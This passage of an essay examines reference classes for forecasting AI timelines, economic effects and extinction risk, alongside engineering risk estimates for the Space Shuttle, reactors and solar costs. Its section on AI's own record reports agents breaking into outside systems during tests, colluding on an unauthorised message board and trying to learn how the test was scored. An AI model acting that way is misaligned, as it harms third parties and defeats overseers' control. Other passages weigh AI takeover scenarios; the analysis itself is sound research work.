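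The second multiplication in updating assumes that being a scout is unrelated to being Canadian, both among payers and among non-payers. If two features overlap, multiplying counts the same evidence twice and makes the forecast too extreme. The forecaster also needs to know how common each feature is among cases with and without the outcome, and past technologies offer few cases of either kind. Averaging is safer when the classes are rival estimates of the same quantity. The classes people propose for a new technology are usually partly rival estimates and partly separate evidence.

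### Combining a class with a model

Forecasters who have recorded how accurate each method was in the past can give more weight to the more accurate ones. If the methods are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each method is inversely proportional to its mean squared error.

Suppose the student with a thesis to finish forecasts 55 days from other students' records, with a typical error of 20 days, and 30 days from her own model, with a typical error of 10. The weights are proportional to 1/400 and 1/100, or 20% and 80%, so the combined forecast is 35 days. If her model is typically off by 40 days instead, the weights are reversed and the combined forecast is 50 days. She can't know which error figure to use until someone has tested the model on other theses. Kahneman and Tversky's ρ presents the same difficulty.

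Using data to set the weights can also go wrong. A comment on Muehlhauser's post discusses work by Monteith and colleagues (2011) on Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to one model, even if every model is wrong and a mixture would predict better. In their tests, a version that assigned probabilities to mixtures of models did better. Forecasters who look for the one right precedent for a new technology risk the same mistake, since it may resemble several past technologies in different respects.

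Another commenter asked whether combining outside views is just an inside view, since someone has to choose the classes and the weights. It partly is. One reply suggested deciding how to choose them before formulating the question, which would at least stop forecasters from adjusting the weights until they like the answer. Forecasters could also publish the forecast under several sets of weights, as in Alfred's table, so that readers can see how much it depends on the forecaster rather than on the past cases.

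## Which past cases have been used for AI, and what do they predict?

People have compared AI with electricity, the start of farming, the arrival of humans among other animals, and failed doomsday prophecies. Each comparison is based on a different feature of AI, and many are used to answer different questions.

| Past cases | Matching feature of AI | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and other general-purpose technologies | Useful in most industries once firms reorganise | About 40 years before large gains in factory productivity |
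| Earlier jumps in economic growth | Could start a faster era of growth | An economy that doubles every few weeks or months |
| Ambitious research programmes | A scientific field is trying to build it | Perhaps a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years |
| Sudden jumps in past technologies | Could improve abruptly | Rare jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress |
| Species that met a more capable one | Could surpass humans in intelligence | Between 0% and 67% died out |
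| Inventions that seemed dangerous | Some people fear it could end humanity | A 0.6% to 6% chance of extinction |
| Prophecies of a new world | Sounds like one of them | Almost none came true |

Several of these rows are compatible, since AI could take a century to invent and then spread quickly. The rows about extinction are harder to reconcile.

### Ambitious research programmes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used past research efforts to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began, who had since learned only how much effort researchers were making and whether they had succeeded. He asked what probability that person should give, in 2021, to AGI being developed by the end of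 2036.

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. With these additions, 64 years without AGI become one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance over the next 16 years is 20%.

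The rule works badly for research. Before the first year, the record contains only the two imaginary trials, which implies a 50% chance of AGI within a year of starting and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose a lower starting chance, 1/N, and a number of imaginary successes, v, that represents how firmly she holds it. The imaginary record then has v successes in vN trials. After n real failures,

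chance that the next trial succeeds = v ÷ (vN + n) = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The chance falls to 1/150 if v is 1, to 1/600 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson found the last two reactions unreasonable and preferred a v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, multiplying the chances of failure for the next m trials gives a simple result:

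chance of success within the next m trials = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets N = 2, meaning a starting chance of 1/2 per year, so the chance by 2036 is 16 ÷ (2 + 64 + 15), or 20%. With N = 300, it is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. Sixty-four years of failure lower a starting chance of 1/2 to 1/66, but they lower a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364.

The answer therefore depends mostly on N, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. The last column applies the formula to each estimate.

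| Class | Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |

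The first class rests on 11 research efforts that took a median of 75 years. The list includes only efforts that succeeded, so Davidson lowered his cautious estimate. The last class is a check on the method. If the same reasoning implied that several world-changing technologies would arrive every decade, the starting chance would be too high.

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the mathematical conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

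### Years, researchers or computing

Counting calendar years treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020. In a second version, Davidson counted a trial each time the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 1%. He assumed that his starting chance of 1/300 a year suited a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI publications had been growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 159, and the 16 future years as about 40:

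40 ÷ (300 + 159 + 39) = 8%

The larger number of past failures lowers the forecast, but the larger number of future attempts raises it by more.

In the third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson estimated that computing had become 100 billion times cheaper since 1956, and that the largest training budget had risen from a nominal $1 to about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3. He expected the price of computing to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and tried two training budgets for that year, $100 million and $100 billion.

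Davidson also had to decide how much computing to treat as equal to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time, so he treated about five doublings of computing as equal to one doubling of research. This gave 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger one. He then averaged in estimates based on the computing done by human brains and by evolution. In some of these, he counted failures only from the time computers became powerful enough to imitate a brain for two weeks, so there were very few. The average rose to 15%.

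| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%, then reduced the weight of the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. This produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

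Other changes mattered less than one might expect. Counting calendar years from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate work, cuts the 4.2% to 0.2%. But giving ancient years less weight, because technology advanced more slowly then, brings the estimate back up to about 3%. Requiring several independent breakthroughs raises the 4.2% slightly, to between 5% and 7%, if the chance of success in the first century stays the same. This is because early success becomes less likely, which leaves more of the probability for later decades.

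The 8% estimate is now out of date. Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems already were, and listed this among the method's weaknesses. Rerunning the calendar-year version at the end of 2026 gives 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. This version counts the years since 2020 only as six more failures, so its estimate falls even though AI's improvement over those years gave little reason for more pessimism.

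The method is more useful for answering the common objection that AI won't arrive soon because researchers have already tried for decades. Karnofsky used it this way in *Forecasting transformative AI*. A few decades of failure are weak evidence when comparable efforts often take that long. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report. His own forecast went well beyond this class, giving transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

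He also considered a much broader class, all the centuries of human existence. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important, so it is very unlikely to be this one. Karnofsky replied that this century is unusual even leaving AI aside, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. That is reasonable, but it amounts to choosing a narrower class.

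### Growth and diffusion

Robin Hanson compares AI with the changes that started new eras of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes his conclusion that each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the last.

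Another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself projected one to two weeks. An outside view can therefore produce a forecast of large change.

The reference class has only three or four jumps in growth rate, depending on whether the early universe counts as an era. The growing quantity also changes from brain size to population to economic output, so it isn't obvious that the jumps are instances of the same thing. Nothing in the pattern shows that AI will cause the next jump. The pattern is better evidence that growth can speed up enormously than that the economy will soon double every two weeks. Karnofsky cites a smoother extrapolation of economic history that puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though growth has been fairly steady for the last 200 years.

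By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use past technologies to argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. The last stages are slow because they depend on people and institutions. Electricity is their main example. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central steam engine with many small motors and rearranged the building around them.

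A clear mechanism and many past cases support this argument. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept rapid progress in AI methods and still expect slow economic change.

Their cases all come from within the industrial era, while Hanson's are transitions between eras. We can't tell from past technologies which group AI belongs to. That depends partly on whether AI systems can take over the work of reorganising firms, which electric motors could not do.

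A related class concerns how smoothly technologies improve. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of several dozen measures, such as the speed of messages and the power of explosives. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced a measure at once by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. So abrupt progress is possible but uncommon. These figures can't simply serve as a base rate for AI, because the researchers looked for likely jumps, and a jump in one measure may not have large effects on the world.

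### Extinctions and dangerous inventions

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made a wide search for classes that could inform the risk of human extinction from superhuman AI. These are his figures for a 50-year period:

| Class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species after a more capable species arrives | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
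| Products with serious defects | Almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Incidents involving AI systems | 0% to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The species figures start from the extinction of about half of large animal species, and two thirds of their genera (groups of related species), after humans arrived. Extinctions were more common in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia. But perhaps the reference class should include other intelligent species, which have caused no known extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and dividing it by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of about 450, depending on how many species count as relevantly intelligent.

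The class also differs from AI in that people design and train AI systems, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans turned out. This difference could matter a lot. On the other hand, a superhuman AI might exceed human abilities by more than humans exceeded those of other animals. Freitas-Groff saw arguments for adjusting the estimate in either direction.

For inventions, he went through a historical list and picked out those for which he could imagine a path to something like extinction. His figures imply nine categories of such inventions, or about 81 if each counts separately. A second definition, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that people consider an extinction risk, implies about seven. None of them caused human extinction. He then used Davidson's formula with N = 2 and v = 0.5:

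chance of extinction from the next one = 1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

Nine harmless categories give 5%, 81 inventions give 0.6%, and seven give 6.3%. These numbers depend heavily on the starting chance of 50%, which Davidson had rejected for AGI as much too high. With a starting chance of 1%, nine harmless categories would give 1 ÷ (100 + 18), or 0.8%. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figures as something like an upper limit.

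The record doesn't rule out much higher risks either. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1% chance of surviving them all. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have been left to record an extinction.

The reference class of known risks includes asteroids and exploding stars, which don't pursue goals or respond to attempts to stop them, so Freitas-Groff expects it to understate the risk from AI. The estimate from product defects depends on whether a car recall is comparable to an AI catastrophe. More than half of car models had a recall, but the chance that a defective part kills the owner is a few in a billion.

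Freitas-Groff's overall estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An ordinary weighted average of his classes gives 3.8%, while a geometric average, which gives small numbers more influence, gives 0.03%. He concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss but that most classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%. The second conclusion seems weaker than the first, since none of the classes contains an AI able to outwit everyone trying to stop it.

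His estimates for AI control over resources are much higher, at 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. They draw on the share of land that humans use, the assets of governments and companies, and the work that machines could automate. But some of these figures are shares rather than probabilities, and an AI could run a fifth of the economy on its owners' instructions without having taken over in the sense that people worry about.

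### When is a comparison a reference class?

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a self-improving AI could rapidly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson opened with the example of companies whose tools help improve other tools. Such loops have long contributed to economic growth, and he thought they were a better guide to how AI would develop than the idea of a sudden explosion of intelligence in one place.

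A LessWrong commenter called taw placed the intelligence explosion among "beliefs in coming of a new world", which taw said had never come true. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) objected that people were using the outside view to end the discussion. He wrote that he could also choose a class, made up of the origin of life and the start of human design. Anyone who expected things to continue much as before would have been badly wrong in both cases. Somebody will be able to name a class that fits whatever AI eventually does.

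Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that experiments with students show the outside view works for repeated, similar tasks, but don't show that it works for a comparison between farming and self-improving AI. Students predict when they will finish an essay more accurately if they remember when they finished the last one. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing balls from a barrel, where a person knows roughly what the next ball will look like after many draws.

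He suggests that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, and that similar forces should be at work in all of them. The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because brains, farms and factories differ so much that AI hardly stands out among them. The second is harder to meet, because checking it requires a theory of what caused each jump.

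Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with the details for years. He sees the inside and outside views as the ends of a scale, with longer chains of reasoning closer to the inside end. He prefers categories that have already proved useful, so he asks how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" have worked for other forecasters. *The Weak Inside View* similarly argues that people who planned for computing progress faster or slower than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did badly, while those who followed the trend did well.

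Yudkowsky seems right that the experiments with students don't carry over to these reference classes. But Hanson's question remains, because reasoning about causes isn't any more accurate just because distant comparisons are weak. Yudkowsky partly accepts this by recommending only weak and vague predictions from causes, although "AI will rapidly improve itself" is a fairly strong prediction.

In a 2005 email exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one writer proposed a reference class of events that people had predicted and described as unlike anything before. Forecasters could count how many of those events happened, and how soon. The other writer replied that someone who has to invent a class can't call the result an outside view. The proposal is still useful for testing predictors, because it would show how often people who predict something unprecedented are right, but it would reveal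 little about which of their predictions to believe.

Even if 200 predictions of a new world had all failed, the formula that Freitas-Groff used would still give the next one a chance of about 0.25%. The estimate also depends on whether the count includes people who correctly expected steam power or computers to transform society. Failed predictions about AI are a closer match, but they were less constant than people often suppose. Karnofsky cites a review that found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that.

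The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects instead that people now use "outside view" for too many things, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that made the term respectable came mainly from reference classes, so it doesn't justify the same trust in the other methods. He recommends that people drop the term and name the method they are using. A milder remedy is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to acknowledge that there are others.

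Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI forecasting, raised a related objection in 2024 to most analogies used in arguments about AI risk. He accepts that analogies can help explain ideas, but thinks people choose them selectively and then treat them as evidence. For example, people can compare AI with an invading species to cause alarm, or with dogs, which were bred to be friendly, to reassure. Neither comparison shows whether AI training works more like evolution in the wild or more like breeding, and researchers have to study the training to find out.

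### Can past technologies inform diffusion but not extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on past technologies to forecast how AI will spread, but in a 2024 essay they argued that no suitable reference class exists for human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observations. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody has a comparable record or a well-tested theory. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution don't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster's good record on elections doesn't prove that she can judge very rare events.

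Freitas-Groff's results support much of this argument. The highest of his overall estimates is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and a government would respond very differently to the two. But if the argument is right, past technologies can't show that the risk is close to zero any more than they can show that it is 10%.

The two positions are consistent to the extent that they concern different outcomes. Many technologies have spread through the economy, and their spread depended on costs, training and regulation, which will also affect AI. None of them could have escaped human control by outwitting people. A reference class can therefore be useful for forecasting one outcome of AI but not another, because it may share with AI only the features that determine the first.

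Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument from diffusion to risk, using the record of past technologies as evidence about catastrophe without putting a number on it. They argue that slow adoption gives society time to notice problems and respond, and that people can keep control of AI much as they have kept control of other technologies. This reasoning works for harms that arise as organisations adopt AI, such as a faulty medical system that spreads from hospital to hospital, but it is weaker if an AI system can cause serious harm before anyone has chosen to adopt it.

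In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson says that a sudden explosion of intelligence is the main justification he understands for working on AI risk now. He then considers a mostly peaceful future without one. The risk looks manageable if past technologies are a good guide, but whether they are depends on whether such an explosion will happen.

### AI's own record

Past AI systems are the closest reference class for future ones, and until recently their record contained little that resembled a loss of control. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents involving deaths in a database of AI incidents. He tried to extrapolate from these to an incident that kills everyone, but none of the curves he fitted passed a goodness-of-fit test. His estimates of the probability ranged from zero to about 0.1% over 50 years, and he considered the exercise nearly uninformative.

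The security incidents of 2026 are more relevant. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

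Anthropic (September 2026) described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

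These cases show directly that capable models can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, that several companies' safeguards have failed, and that agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. They also weaken the comparison with electricity. A factory owner had to buy a motor before it could affect the factory, but Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems.

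Past AI incidents don't yet provide a reliable base rate. The 700 agents that joined the July attack shared a model, a test and a message board, so they don't count as 700 independent cases. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many comparable tests had no incident. Four incidents would be a rate of 0.4% in a thousand tests, but 0.0004% in a million. The tests also asked models to hack, so the rate among models doing office work is probably different. Developers also change their models and safeguards after such incidents, which makes past incidents a less reliable guide to future ones.

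The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction or a permanent loss of control. Learning how a test is scored is a limited goal that doesn't require holding on to power against people trying to take it back. Investigators could also reconstruct what the agents had done, whereas an AI able to keep control would have to defeat such an investigation or make it irrelevant. The record also includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

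## How did base rates and engineering models do on earlier new technologies?

It is too early to score most forecasts of AI's effects, but engineers also estimated the dangers and costs of several earlier technologies, some of which now have long records. They based a few of these estimates on the outcomes of older machines and others on models of how the new machine would behave.

### The Space Shuttle

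The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one loss in 68 flights.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The chance of two or more losses in the shuttle's 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

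A base rate was also available. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two solid boosters, so 1 in 50 per booster meant about 1 in 25 per flight. *Challenger* broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight, after a booster seal leaked. That match is partly luck, because one failure is weak evidence about a rate. NASA then redesigned the boosters, and none of the next 220 destroyed a Shuttle. At a failure rate of 1 in 50, the chance of that was about 1%, so the old rate was too high for the new design.

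NASA officials had rejected this class because the older rockets carried no people. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred the Shuttle's own record of 24 successes, but a vehicle with a 1 in 25 risk of failure per flight would complete 24 flights safely more than a third of the time. Some of those successes were also flights on which hot gas had eroded the seals, in one case a third of the way to the depth at which they failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all.

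Other analysts estimated the risk for the whole vehicle. The later ones used **probabilistic risk assessment**, a structural model that lists the ways a machine can fail, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, collected the results:

| Year | Method | Risk of losing the crew, per flight |
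|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach that drew more on failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Risk assessment of some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar assessment, never published | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full risk assessments | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

The 1983 estimate was too high by a factor of about two, which is impressive given that the vehicle had barely flown. The full assessments were closer, but they were made with knowledge of both accidents.

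The average of 1 in 68 also hides large changes in risk. A later NASA study, reported by collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. These hindsight figures may be somewhat too high, since they imply only a 7% chance of reaching the 25th flight without a loss. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk just before *Challenger* was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights and then dropped in steps after the accidents. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam, because more debris hit the Shuttle.

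New launchers generally fail more often than old ones. Among 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments usually underestimate early failures because they model a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have removed many of its faults.

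Benjamin and colleagues use such records to correct the models. They estimate that the early risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed very quickly, and three times for the American Atlas. The two risks were almost the same for Delta, which reused a rocket whose faults had already been found. An engineer can therefore keep the detailed model and multiply its risk estimate by a factor from comparable projects, much as Flyvbjerg adds an uplift to a budget. To choose the factor, the engineer still has to decide whether the new rocket is more like Soyuz or Delta.

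### Nuclear reactors

The first official risk figure for reactors came from a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked them in 1957 how likely an accident was in which the cooling, the emergency cooling and the containment all failed. The Commission put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody knew or ever would know the exact figure.

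The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used **fault trees** instead. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling stops only when two pumps fail, and each fails 1 time in 100, the tree gives odds of 1 in 10,000. The true figure is higher if a single flood can stop both pumps, and the tree leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Reactor Safety Study* notes that the odds were realistic only if the engineers had enough data and imagination.

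The study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The observed rate depends on how one counts:

| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide to the end of 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
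| The same, with Fukushima's three melted reactors counted separately | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 7 |
| Accidents worldwide up to Chernobyl | 2 | About 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |
| Only accidents of a kind the study had covered | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 |
| US commercial reactors up to Three Mile Island | 1 | About 400 | 1 in 400 | 50 |

Stopping the count on the day of an accident makes any technology look dangerous, so the figures that end with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island are too high. The most favorable figure leaves out both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues exclude Three Mile Island because the study had not allowed for the poor control-room instruments there, and Chernobyl because the operators' actions were beyond the scope of risk analyses at the time. Excluding them is reasonable when testing the model on the scenarios it covers, but people living near a reactor are also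 exposed to the scenarios it leaves out.

The study (report number WASH-1400) also modelled American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. The choice of outcome also matters. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* looks at the small release of radioactivity rather than the damage to the core, and finds the accident consistent with the study.

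Three accidents occurred in 15,080 reactor-years, so the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was probably too low. If that had been the true rate everywhere, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, reports Rasmussen's observation that a later study, NUREG-1150, gave a similar core-melt probability. This agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right, because two studies that use similar methods can leave out the same things.

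A simple base rate would have done worse than the fault trees. Just before Three Mile Island, American reactors had run for 400 reactor-years without a meltdown, from which Laplace's rule would have given a risk of about 1 in 400 per reactor-year. That is 12 times the worldwide rate in the first row of the table, whereas the fault trees' estimate was too low by a factor of four. With fault trees, engineers could estimate the risk of an accident that had never happened from the records of pumps and valves, which had failed many times. The trees could also show where to look for trouble. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* quotes a passage crediting Rasmussen's team with predicting several details of Three Mile Island that earlier experts had missed.

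### The price of solar power

Structural models can also be too pessimistic about a technology. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made these projections using models of the energy system and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left the cost at 77% of its starting level, and the most optimistic at more than half. The actual cost fell to about 20% of its starting level.

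Way and colleagues used a simpler method, Wright's law, which says that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles:

cost = constant × (total production to date)^(−b)

If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, four doublings turn $100 into $41. The forecaster estimates that percentage from the technology's own past, so this is a trend rather than a base rate. A reference class of other technologies is used to check how far such trends go wrong. Researchers took 50 technologies and made forecasts from various past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data from before each date. Across roughly 6,000 forecasts, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. In 2010, other researchers used Wright's law to publish a forecast of 2020 solar costs, which was also far more accurate than the energy models'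 projections from that time.

Many of the energy models also used Wright's law, but their builders limited how fast solar power could spread and set a floor on its cost. Without such limits, the models tended to switch to the cheapest technology implausibly fast. Actual costs fell below several of the floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical support for such floors. They accept that there are probably limits on how fast solar power can spread, but conclude that the models' limits were much too strict.

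The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Their builders called the results projections to signal that they were not forecasts, and the 2,905 runs came from only nine teams, so they are far from independent. The models also do better on mature fuels such as coal and oil. Wright's law needs a figure for future production, and the historical tests used the true one. Forecasters have to estimate that figure, often by fitting an S-shaped curve to past growth, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) finds biases in the standard ways of doing so.

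The forecaster must also know that the technology is the kind that gets cheaper. Way and colleagues say that most technologies don't. Inflation-adjusted fossil fuel prices have been roughly flat for 140 years, and nuclear power has sometimes become more expensive. By 2010, solar power's costs had been falling for decades, but someone forecasting from its first commercial use in 1958 would have had no trend to extend.

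### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, in a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. No one had ever heated air that much, so the physicists had to calculate the risk. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, judged the probability very low. But when the first bomb was tested in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

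Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full argument the following year. A reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and divided the loss by the gain to get a safety factor, which had to stay above 1. Where they lacked data, they made the most pessimistic assumption they could defend, such as that nitrogen nuclei fused about as often as their size allowed. The loss still exceeded the gain throughout the range, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose.

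The report correctly concluded that the air would not burn. In the early 1950s, experiments with an accelerator built at Oak Ridge showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. The calculation needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, so errors in the cautious direction did no harm. It left out a reaction that had no bearing on ignition. Neutrons from later bomb tests turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s had roughly doubled the concentration of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

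The designers of the Castle Bravo test, held at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, expected a yield of five to six megatons and got 15, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to react and thought lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, but lithium-7 supplied much of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as a failure of the model rather than the theory, since the designers understood the physics but had applied it too narrowly.

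Experience with earlier tests didn't help either. The closest precedent was a single test in 1952, called Mike, which was similar to Bravo in size and place. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history published by a US defence agency, gives Mike's expected yield as 10 megatons and its actual yield as 10.4, which could only have encouraged the designers. But Mike had burned liquid deuterium, so its success was no evidence of how the lithium in Bravo's fuel would behave, and that determined Bravo's yield. Mike had also left surprisingly little measurable fallout. Partly for that reason, Bravo's planners decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

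The prediction could easily have been too high instead. Five weeks later, Koon, another bomb in the same series, yielded 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1 megaton.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

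Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw raises the total risk to about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

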